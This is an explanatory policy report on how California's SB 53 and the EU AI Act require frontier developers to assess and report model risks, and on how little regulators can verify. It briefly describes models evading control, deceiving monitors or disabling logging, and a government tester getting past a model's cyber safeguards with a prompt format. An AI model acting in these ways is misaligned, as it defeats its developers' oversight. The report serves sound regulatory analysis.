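# Reporting internal AI capability assessments to regulators under California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act

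## What the two laws regulate and what counts as checking a claim

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act both require companies that build the most advanced AI models to assess and report on those models' severe risks. In California, the confidential reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. In the EU, they go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

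Under both laws, the developer designs and runs the tests, chooses the pass mark, holds the model and writes the account that the regulator reads. An official who doubts a figure in that account has little to check it against, because the model and the test logs are on the company's servers. In September 2026, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

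### What an internal capability assessment contains

An internal capability assessment consists of a developer's own tests of what its model can do and its judgement of the risk that follows. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could carry out a cyberattack without human help. Its staff build 40 simulated office networks and tell the model to break into each. The model gets into 12, a score of 30%. The company had decided beforehand that 50% would mark a dangerous level of skill, so it concludes that the model poses no serious cyber risk. It may tell the regulator only that the model scored below its threshold.

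That line depends on a series of choices, starting with the task set. If ten of the 40 networks contain a fault that makes them impossible to enter, excluding them raises the success rate from 30% to 40% with the same 12 successes.

Developers save versions of a model, called snapshots, during training, and a score applies only to the snapshot tested. If staff ran the test in March and engineers kept training the model until May, the 30% describes a version that is no longer in use.

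Elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's full ability, can matter more than either. It covers how many attempts the model gets, which tools it has, how long it may work, and whether the testers first remove the training that makes it refuse requests to hack. If the 12 successes came from a single attempt at each network, and ten attempts at each would get the model into 22, the score would rise to 55%. Both scores would be accurate, but the higher one would put the same model over the threshold.

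The company also chose the threshold itself, and another company might have set it at 30%. The last step, from score to risk, is an argument rather than a measurement. The company could argue that simulated networks have no security staff watching them, so even a score of 55% would not carry over to a well-defended bank. It might be right, but repeating the test would not settle the question.

Neither law makes these choices for the company. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer defines its own thresholds and describes in a public document how it uses them. The European duty is somewhat stricter. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and must document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*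 on these models. The provider still chooses the 40 networks and the number of attempts.

### Whom the laws cover, and since when

Both laws sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Compute is a crude proxy for capability, but a company can estimate it before training starts. The European entries below take their definitions from the European Commission's *Article 3* and their thresholds from its *Article 51*, which give the official text of the Act.

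| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption |
| Revenue | Over $500 million in the previous year, for the heavier duties | No revenue test |
| Who has duties | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model | A provider that places such a model on the EU market |
| Start of duties | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025 |
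| Start of enforcement | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and SB 53 also has a revenue test that exempts smaller developers from some duties. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's rules for the most capable models but outside SB 53, whatever its developer's revenue. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has revenue of $100 million is a "frontier developer" in California but not a "large frontier developer". It must publish a basic report when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents. It need not publish a safety framework or send Cal OES confidential summaries of risk from internal use (the developer's use of its own model inside the company). In the EU, the same start-up would have the full set of duties.

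California's threshold is fixed, and the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adjust a finished model), so splitting the work into stages does not keep a model below it. The EU's threshold allows exceptions in both directions. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the same notice that its model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. In an older Q&A on the Act, the Commission said that training at the 10^25 level cost tens of millions and that only a handful of companies made such models.

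The compute figure is another number that the developer has and the regulator does not. California's legislators seem to have recognized this, since they told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to aim for ones that parties other than the developer can verify. The first report is due by 1 January 2027.

"Placing on the market" means first making a model available in the EU in the course of business, and the EU duties also apply to companies based outside the EU. SB 53 has no equivalent condition, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training. Whether the EU duties apply to a model that a company uses only internally is disputed, and a later section discusses this.

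Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after it passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The European duties began earlier, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, a year later (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). During that year, the AI Office offered to work closely with companies that had adopted the EU's voluntary Code of Practice and to treat gaps in their compliance as good faith. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

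### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

A developer has to report only on the kinds of risk that the law defines, so the definitions decide what a regulator will hear about. California's is narrow and countable. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, including storing it or using it, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of three things:

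- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 also excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of the model with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

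The invented company's cyber score shows how much this wording leaves out. If a criminal directs the model through each step of an attack, that counts as human oversight, so the cyberattack clause does not cover the attack, however much the victims lose. A thousand separate thefts of $2 million each total $2 billion, but none reaches the threshold on its own.

AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the work of developing AI systems, is not on SB 53's list of harms. A model that did most of a laboratory's research and halved the time to its successor would not pose a catastrophic risk under the statute for that reason alone. Automation counts only if it could lead to a listed harm, for example if a model that writes training code could use its access to escape the developer's control, and deaths or damage on the required scale could follow. The statute does require a large developer's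 framework to cover risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms, but this duty is also limited to catastrophic risk as defined. On this wording, a developer that saw no foreseeable path from research automation to a listed harm would seem free to leave automation out of its summaries to Cal OES.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists recursive self-improvement, which it describes as AI fully automating AI research, among the challenges California has yet to meet. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released the recommendations of a four-member expert panel. They include a state power to cap such self-improvement (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026) and a requirement that developers disclose how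 much computing power they use to automate AI development (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). These are proposals for new legislation, so SB 53 probably does not already require the disclosure.

The EU's term, "systemic risk", is defined more loosely. It covers risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. The risk must also be able to spread at scale from the model's maker through the businesses that build on it. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, does not require the harm to come from a single incident, and has no closed list of harms, so the thousand thefts could qualify.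 It also does not mention research automation, but does not exclude it.

That breadth makes the definition harder to apply, because a provider and the Commission can argue for a long time over what makes an impact "significant", whereas a court can count 50 casualties. The threshold also changes over time, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A model that qualifies by that measure today may not in three years.

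### Four levels of checking

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the legislators cited in SB 53, gave its ethos as "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the law follows that approach by trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while it also "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". (The report's writers include one who now works at Cal OES and another at the AI developer Anthropic.) By contrast, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

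This disagreement is partly about the word "verify", which can mean anything from reading a letter to repeating an experiment. The scale below, which was created for this report and appears in neither law, separates four things a regulator may be able to do with a developer's claim. It measures verification power, which is the legal and practical ability of an outside body to check a developer's statement against evidence the developer did not select. The example claim is the 30% score.

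At the first level, the regulator receives a statement that the model scored 30% against a threshold of 50%. It can check that 30 is less than 50 and compare the figure with last quarter's or a rival's, but it cannot find out about the run with ten attempts. Cal OES is at this level under SB 53. The statute requires the agency to set up a channel for the confidential summaries and guard them closely, but gives it no power to demand the logs behind a summary. On that point the advocacy group's reading is closer to the text, although whistleblowers or a lawsuit by the Attorney General may reveal information that the agency cannot demand.

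At the second level, the regulator compels answers and underlying records. It demands the logs of every run on the 40 networks and finds the 55%. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require information and documents from providers, and can fine them for refusal alone. This power is limited because the company still does the searching, officials have to know what to ask for, and there are no logs for runs that were never made.

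At the third level, the regulator inspects or interviews on its own initiative. Officials visit the company, choose which files to open, and talk to the engineer who ran the test. For example, she might mention that the score came from the March snapshot, although her colleagues have been using the May version for weeks. Officials would not have learned this by demanding the March logs. SB 53 does not give Cal OES the power to inspect or interview in this way.

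At the fourth level, the regulator reruns the test. It might build 40 networks that the company has never seen, allow the model ten attempts at each, and find that it breaks into 24, or 60%. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists access to models for evaluation among the Commission's new powers. If a law grants this access without the power to inspect, officials must take the company's word that the model they tested is the one its staff use. The regulator also needs enough computing power for the 400 runs and people who can tell from the transcripts whether a failure was due to the model or to a fault in the test.

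## California's confidential summaries of risk from internal use

A company can use a frontier model internally for months before release, for example to write code or run experiments, and some models never go on sale. SB 53's public transparency reports do not cover this period, because a developer must publish one only when it makes a model available to others. Before release, California relies mainly on one sentence, subdivision (d) of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. It requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

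Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders can judge what the reporting duty achieves only from the text of the law, its legislative history, and whatever the companies choose to announce.

### What a developer has to send

SB 53 does not list what the summary of risk from internal use must contain, although it does so for transparency reports and critical safety incident reports. In a transparency report, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and what else it did under its framework. A report of a critical safety incident must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The invented company of the previous section, whose model broke into 12 of 40 simulated networks, could send Cal OES a summary that gives both numbers, the number of attempts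 and the date of the snapshot. Its summary could instead be a single line saying that it had assessed cyber risk from internal use and found it below its threshold. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should rule out a one-line summary that conceals a bad result, but the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

"Any assessment" can mean every assessment, so that a company with five would have to summarise all five, including any with bad results. It can also mean "an assessment, if there is one". The two readings are compatible, and the phrase probably means both. Section 22757.13, which sets up the filing channel, has slightly wider wording and refers to assessments of the "potential for" catastrophic risk. That wording would count against a company which argued that it could leave an assessment out of its summaries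 because it found no serious risk and so was not "of catastrophic risk". Neither section defines an assessment. A signed report from the safety team clearly qualifies, but messages in which two engineers work out whether a new model could switch off its own monitoring probably do not, even if they are more candid than the report.

The words "resulting from internal use" describe the risk, not the assessment, and the same test can bear on more than one risk. The result of the company's 40-network test belongs in the public report at release if the company ran the test to decide whether to sell the model, but in a summary to Cal OES if it ran the test to decide whether the model may work unsupervised overnight on the company's own code. The regulator has to rely on the company's account of why it ran the test. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but it does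 not define internal use.

A second limit comes from the threshold of 10^26 training operations for a "frontier model". A snapshot from partway through training, at 6 × 10^25 operations, is arguably not yet a frontier model, even if engineers already use it every day.

The three-month interval is a default. A developer can replace it by writing to Cal OES, without the agency's consent. The new schedule must be "reasonable", but the statute gives Cal OES no procedure for rejecting one, so the question would presumably reach a court only if the Attorney General sued. A yearly summary might be reasonable for a company that trains one model a year, but it would be hard to defend for a company whose staff switch to a new snapshot every few weeks. The provision ends "with written updates, as appropriate", and it is unclear whether the developer must update its schedule or its summaries. A company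 that finds a serious error two weeks after filing has to correct it if the words refer to summaries, but can wait for the next summary if they refer to the schedule.

On either reading, summaries are due on calendar dates that don't depend on anything about the model. A company must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model, but no equivalent rule requires it to send Cal OES a summary before internal use begins. Suppose a company files a summary on 31 March and its staff start using a much stronger model on 1 April. The next summary is due on 30 June. By then the model will have been in use inside the company's systems for three months, and it may already be on sale.

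### Whether a developer must assess anything

Subdivision (d) requires a developer to send Cal OES summaries of its assessments, but does not itself require the developer to carry any out. Any obligation to do so has to come from the developer's frontier AI framework, a public safety document covered in a later section. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "assessing and managing" catastrophic risk from internal use, and how it reviews its assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company. The developer must then comply with its framework. A developer that promises assessments in its framework must therefore carry them out and summarise them for Cal OES.

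How many assessments a company has to summarize depends on what it has promised to do. A company that promises to test every model before first internal use and again every 90 days would produce several assessments a year for each model. One that promises to consider internal use as part of its testing before release would produce perhaps one, just before launch, when the risky period of internal use is nearly over. Both could be in full compliance, but the more careful company would have more to report and more statements to defend, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

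Two readings of SB 53 differ on whether a framework could say that the company does not assess internal use at all. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a Washington policy group, says the law requires an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, says the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. If "whether" is right, a company could lawfully explain that it does not. The enacted words somewhat favour the Forum's reading, since it is difficult to describe an approach to assessing a risk without having one. But the statute sets no minimum frequency or depth, so a company's approach could involve very little assessment.

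Unlike many reporting regimes, SB 53 does not require a company to file a "nil return", a form stating that there is nothing to report. If a quarter passes without a filing, Cal OES cannot tell whether the company made no assessments, moved to a slower schedule based on its own reading of the rules, or broke the law.

### How publication became a confidential summary

The idea of covering internal use came from a working group that Governor Newsom set up after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI bill, in 2024. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group. In their June 2025 report, they warned that sufficiently capable systems might deceive their operators and get around safety mechanisms. They concluded that oversight had to extend to internal testing and safety controls, and noted that rules on internal deployment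 are common for other high-risk technologies. They did not specify who should receive what information, or how often.

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 would have required large developers to publish their internal-use assessments on their websites. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysed the bill for a hearing on 16 July. Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, accepted further amendments from the committee that month, and the table compares that version with the law as it now stands.

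| | July 2025 bill, with the committee's amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer hands over | The assessment | A summary of the assessment |
| Who can read it | Anyone | People with a specific need to know |
| Subject | Catastrophic risk or dangerous capabilities | Catastrophic risk |
| Schedule | Stated in days in a public document | Every three months, or as the developer tells Cal OES |
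| Omissions | Developer may redact, must describe why, and must keep the original for five years | No rule for summaries |
| First time a model reaches a danger threshold | Developer must tell the Attorney General within 15 days | No separate report |

The last two rows may matter as much to a regulator as the change from publication to confidentiality. Under the threshold rule, the invented company would have had 15 days to tell the Attorney General when its model first reached 50% on the 40 networks, whether or not it planned to release the model. Under the enacted law, the company can wait until its next summary to report the same result.

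The rule on omissions also stopped covering the internal-use reports, though this change is harder to notice. SB 53 still lets developers redact text and requires them to keep the unredacted version for five years, but only for documents they publish. The internal-use reports fell outside that provision once they were no longer public. A company that leaves the failed test out of its summary does not have to indicate the omission, and the redaction rule does not require it to keep the full assessment.

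Two other provisions of the July bill would have made assessments easier to check. Developers would have had to state how far outsiders could reproduce their results, and from 2030 independent auditors would have had access to all the materials a company produced to comply with the Act. Wiener's amendments of 5 September removed both provisions and redirected incident reports from the Attorney General to Cal OES.

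In their September analysis, the staff explained these changes only by listing them among several ways the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". They kept their original justification for the internal-use clause, that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, but cut the July sentence saying that publication would let decision-makers, experts and the public understand and prepare for such risks. In July they had also written that the bill would give "insight and scrutiny" from initial training onwards, which they changed in September to "some insight and scrutiny".

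Industry groups had objected in July to how much the bill made companies publish. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce compared requiring companies to describe their cybersecurity practices in detail to a bank posting a plan of its security cameras online. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued that detailed transparency reports would take away developers' competitive edge and reveal a model's weaknesses to malicious actors. These objections concerned the safety protocols and the reports published when a model is released, but they are stronger for a model that competitors do not yet know exists.

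In a joint letter reprinted in the September analysis, the Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to the summaries even though they would be confidential. They called the quarterly schedule "unnecessary" and warned that Cal OES would have to protect the summaries from cybercriminals and foreign adversaries, and that without strong safeguards the requirement could make people less safe. They quoted the working group's report, which the clause's supporters also relied on. The working group had advised that general facts about risks can be public but that details of specific vulnerabilities need careful handling.

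Supporters left less evidence of what they thought of the change. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, wrote with allied groups that the duty to manage internal-use risk directly mirrored the working group's recommendations. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) repeats their letter, but the letter still has incident reports going to the Attorney General, so it evidently describes the earlier bill. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did comment on the later version. Its letter of support, in the September committee analysis, lists the confidential summaries among the bill's requirements and describes the requirements as a whole as practices that Anthropic and many other developers already follow. The company argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure.

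### What happens to a summary after filing

Developers file their periodic summaries through an online portal described in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that coordinates the state's cybersecurity work. The portal also accepts critical safety incident reports from developers and the public. Cal OES introduces the portal by explaining the need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but for the summaries the page only reproduces the text of subdivision (d). It provides no template or list of questions, so two companies could follow it faithfully and submit very different documents.

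Cal OES must take all necessary precautions to protect the summaries it receives from unauthorised access and to restrict them to personnel with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which ordinarily lets members of the public request documents from state agencies.

Incident reports have the same exemption, but the law provides for more use of them within government. Section 22757.13 says that Cal OES "shall review" incident reports from developers. Cal OES must receive and protect the summaries, but it has no duty to review them. The Attorney General and Cal OES may share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the provision allowing this does not mention internal-use summaries. From January 2027, Cal OES must also publish an annual report with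 anonymised information about incidents, which does not include the summaries.

The law doesn't expressly allow officials to share these summaries, and that omission can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, legislators named two kinds of document that officials may pass on and deliberately left out the third. On a looser reading, the "need to know" rule is not expressly confined to Cal OES's own staff, and a lawyer in the Attorney General's office who suspects a false filing surely needs to know what it contains. The second reading makes more practical sense, because only the Attorney General can bring a case. Still, a Cal OES official would have no clear statutory route for sending a worrying summary to the Governor or a federal agency, although there is one for incident reports.

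Section 22757.13 of SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's, but only for reporting critical safety incidents. The September committee analysis describes this option more broadly, as though it covered the whole bill. Under the statute's text, however, a developer that follows the federal rule satisfies only "this section", and the duty to send summaries is in section 22757.12. On this wording, a developer that reported its incidents to the federal government would still have to send California its summaries.

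### What Cal OES can ask for

A Cal OES official can ask a developer how many attempts the model had at each network, but neither section requires the developer to answer. Neither section lets the agency demand the full assessment or inspect anything. Section 22757.13 authorises Cal OES to write regulations only to recognise federal incident rules. The agency could publish guidance on what a good summary contains, but it would have trouble penalising a company for ignoring it.

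The vetoed SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General redacted copies of developers' records and the authority to request unredacted ones. SB 53 gives him no similar authority to request more than the summary before suing. If he sued, he might obtain the full assessment through ordinary court procedure, assuming the company had kept it. But he would first need a reason to sue, and a bland summary is unlikely to give him one.

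Cal OES can still compare a summary with the company's public framework to see whether the company carried out the assessments it promised. Once the model goes on sale, the agency can also compare the summary with the public transparency report. If a company told Cal OES in March that its model scored 30% and published a score of 55% in June, an official could reasonably wonder what had changed.

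A third comparison is with incident reports, which must state whether internal use was involved. A summary might describe reliable monitoring of the model's work inside the company, while an incident report three weeks later might describe a model that had deceived those monitors. Comparisons like these can catch a careless or inconsistent company, but not one that leaves the same bad result out of every document. They also require someone at Cal OES with the time to read everything and the knowledge to notice inconsistencies.

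The state's budget estimates suggest that such people are few. An Assembly floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), repeats an estimate that Cal OES's continuing costs under the bill might reach the low millions of dollars a year, depending mostly on staffing. That sum covers all the agency's work under the Act. Under the estimate, Cal OES would "receive" the summaries but "review" the incident reports. The Department of Justice estimated its own costs under the earlier bill at about $2 million a year, which, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, would have paid for outside consultants and eight staff (attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries). Both figures are 2025 forecasts and do not show whom Cal OES has since hired. But a budget of that size would not pay for a team able to rerun a frontier developer's tests, even if the law allowed it.

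### What the public knows about the filings

If the first three-month period started when the law took effect on 1 January 2026, a developer's first summary under the default schedule was due around the start of April and its third around the start of October. The public does not know whether any company has met these dates. A developer must give its schedule to Cal OES in writing, but SB 53 does not require it to tell anyone else, so the public learns the schedule only if the company announces it. This applies to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Under the July bill, readers could have looked up the interval in each company's safety protocol and noticed when a report was late.

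Companies must publish their frameworks, which give some idea of what an internal-use assessment might cover. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, becoming the first major AI company to set out its plans for the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic lists the risks it assesses as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; AI sabotage; and loss of control. It uses a tiered system to judge a model's capabilities against them. Sabotage and loss of control bear most directly on internal use, because a model that works on its developer's own code and servers has the best opportunity for both. The framework describes what Anthropic says it assesses, but the results for any model it uses only internally would be in the confidential summaries, unless the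 company chose to publish them too.

Because the filings are secret, outsiders cannot find out how many summaries Cal OES has received, which companies sent them, how long they are, whether any described a serious risk, or whether an official ever replied with a question. The annual report on incidents will not provide this information either, so nobody outside the companies and the state government can say whether the duty is working.

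### The argument over secrecy

The security case for confidentiality is strongest for the assessments that matter most. Suppose a company finds that its model can disable the logging on the company's servers in one attempt out of five, and writes down how. The document would help the company's engineers fix the fault, but it could also help a thief steal the model. A foreign intelligence service might learn from even a short summary which company had the most capable unreleased system and how well it was guarded. There is also a commercial reason for confidentiality, since competitors who read an assessment of an unreleased model would learn what is coming and roughly when.

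Confidential filing may also encourage candour, which is a less obvious reason for it but perhaps the better one. A safety team that expects journalists, competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers to read its assessment may soften its conclusions, or discuss the worst ones aloud without writing them down. Subdivision (d) makes this worse because its duty applies only to assessments that exist. If every assessment had to be published, a company worried about its exposure could do fewer of them, and confidential filing weakens that incentive.

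The July bill would already have let developers redact whatever was necessary to protect security or trade secrets, as long as they described what kind of material they had removed and why. Redactions could have kept a thief from learning how a model disabled logging, for example, while the public would still have learned that the company had assessed the model, and perhaps whether it had passed. The industry coalition replied in September that having to justify redactions was less effective than not having to disclose sensitive material at all. The Chamber of Progress had argued in July that even describing a redaction could expose sensitive information. These objections have some merit when the mere existence of a model is secret, but they are less persuasive when much of the industry already knows about it.

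Publication would also have let more people check the claims, in ways that Cal OES cannot. Outsiders could not have rerun the tests before the model's release, but afterwards independent testers could have compared its behaviour with what the company had written months earlier. The company's own staff would have been even better placed to check, and SB 53 protects some employees who report misleading figures to the authorities. An engineer who ran the test with ten attempts and got 55% would recognise a published figure of 30% as misleading, but she may never see that figure if it goes only to Cal OES.

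Confidentiality is easier to defend when it gives the regulator a fuller account than the public would get. Companies hand over sensitive records when they trust the agency to keep them private. California's legislators removed public access but also reduced the required filing from an assessment to a summary, without giving Cal OES the right to request the rest. They could have kept the summaries confidential and given Cal OES access to the underlying documents, which would have met most of the objections about thieves and competitors. They could also have required the agency to publish a yearly count of the filings and the names of companies that missed a deadline, which would reveal very little about any model.

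## California's duty to publish a safety framework and follow it

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk in general. It must also publish a transparency report describing what it did about a particular model before releasing it. Journalists, competitors and advocacy groups can search these public documents for contradictions, which they cannot do with the confidential summaries. The developer must follow its framework, but it writes the framework itself, and one of the first public disputes under the law, in February 2026, was about what a company's own wording meant.

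### What a framework must contain

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. Some concern management, such as following national and international standards, protecting unreleased models from theft, responding to critical safety incidents and making sure staff carry out the framework. The passages on thresholds, outside evaluators and internal use are more useful to a regulator who wants to check a capability claim.

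The company must explain how it uses thresholds to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards it applies as a result. The invented company with the 40 simulated networks could promise not to let a model work unsupervised if it breaks into half of those networks within ten attempts at each. Or it could write only that it runs appropriate tests and applies appropriate safeguards. Both statements describe an approach, but while anyone with the test logs could show that the company had broken the first, it is hard to think of conduct that would clearly break the second.

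The framework must also describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but SB 53 does not require the company to hire any. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company designates as its framework under SB 53, commits it to very little on this point. It states that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which the company could comply with without consulting anyone.

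The passages on internal use can be just as loosely worded. OpenAI applies its risk processes to models it has released and "in some cases internally", for the risk that a model gets around oversight, but it does not say which cases. If an engineer reported that an unreleased model had gone untested, an outsider could not tell from this wording whether OpenAI had broken its framework.

A company must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Read literally, these rules would let a company loosen a threshold, release a model that exceeds the old threshold the next day, and tell the public almost a month later. A court might hold the company to the published version until the new one appeared, but the statute leaves this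 unclear.

### What a company publishes at release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when or before it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers add the summaries of risk assessments described in the previous section. They also explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report.

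A developer can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies often publish with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with a coding model in February, is an informative example. The card reports that the model scored 90% on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 challenges that involve finding and exploiting flaws in web applications. It also discloses that OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 because of technical problems, and that the score measures success on a single attempt, estimated from three runs of each challenge. For a separate set of hacking puzzles, OpenAI measured whether the model could succeed within 12 attempts.

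A reader needs details like these to interpret the invented company's 30%, but SB 53 requires only a summary. OpenAI also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, needed about ten hours to find one prompt format that got past the model's cyber safeguards on many different requests. A less candid developer could say only that the institute had tested the model, unless omitting the result made its account misleading.

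Developers may redact these public documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, so readers can usually tell that something is missing. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 gives neither the public nor Cal OES a right to see it, so its main use would be as evidence in a lawsuit.

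### False statements, broken promises and the price of each

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but unreasonable statement can still violate it.

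Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation from making a false statement. A company that promised a test and skipped it would break the law even if it openly admitted this. The good-faith exception would not protect the company, because it covers only statements.

The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes a false report violates SB 53 but faces no civil penalty under it.

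These rules also cover the confidential summaries, since the ban is not limited to public statements. Suppose the invented company tells Cal OES that its model scored 30%, below the 50% threshold, but leaves out the run with ten attempts, in which the model scored 55%. The summary could be misleading even though every figure in it is accurate. The company might answer that its framework specifies one attempt per network and that it reported the result in good faith. That defence would be much weaker if the Attorney General had a manager's email telling staff to leave out the second run.

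He would probably never see that email, because a bland summary would give him no reason to sue. A company that left the 55% out of all its documents would mainly have to worry about an incident that led to a lawsuit, or about its own employees.

The maximum penalty is also small compared with the revenue of any company it applies to. For one violation, it is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Penalties for several violations could add up, but SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. If a company uses a model for 100 days without a promised safeguard, the state could argue for 100 violations, with a maximum total penalty of $100 million, while the company could argue for one, with a maximum of $1 million.

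### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the release broke the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group said OpenAI had not put in place safeguards that its own safety policy required for a model with this level of hacking ability.

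That policy was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model has High cyber capability if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by carrying out whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it did so as a precaution, because it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

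The framework lists the safeguards required for that level. One entry calls for safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. Misalignment here means a model working against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its monitors or sabotaging research. An adjacent column explains the risk in terms of what a model might do to OpenAI's own safeguards "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

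OpenAI argued that the condition in the second column also applies to the safeguards in the first. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous", said it had intended to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and promised to clarify this in future versions. OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

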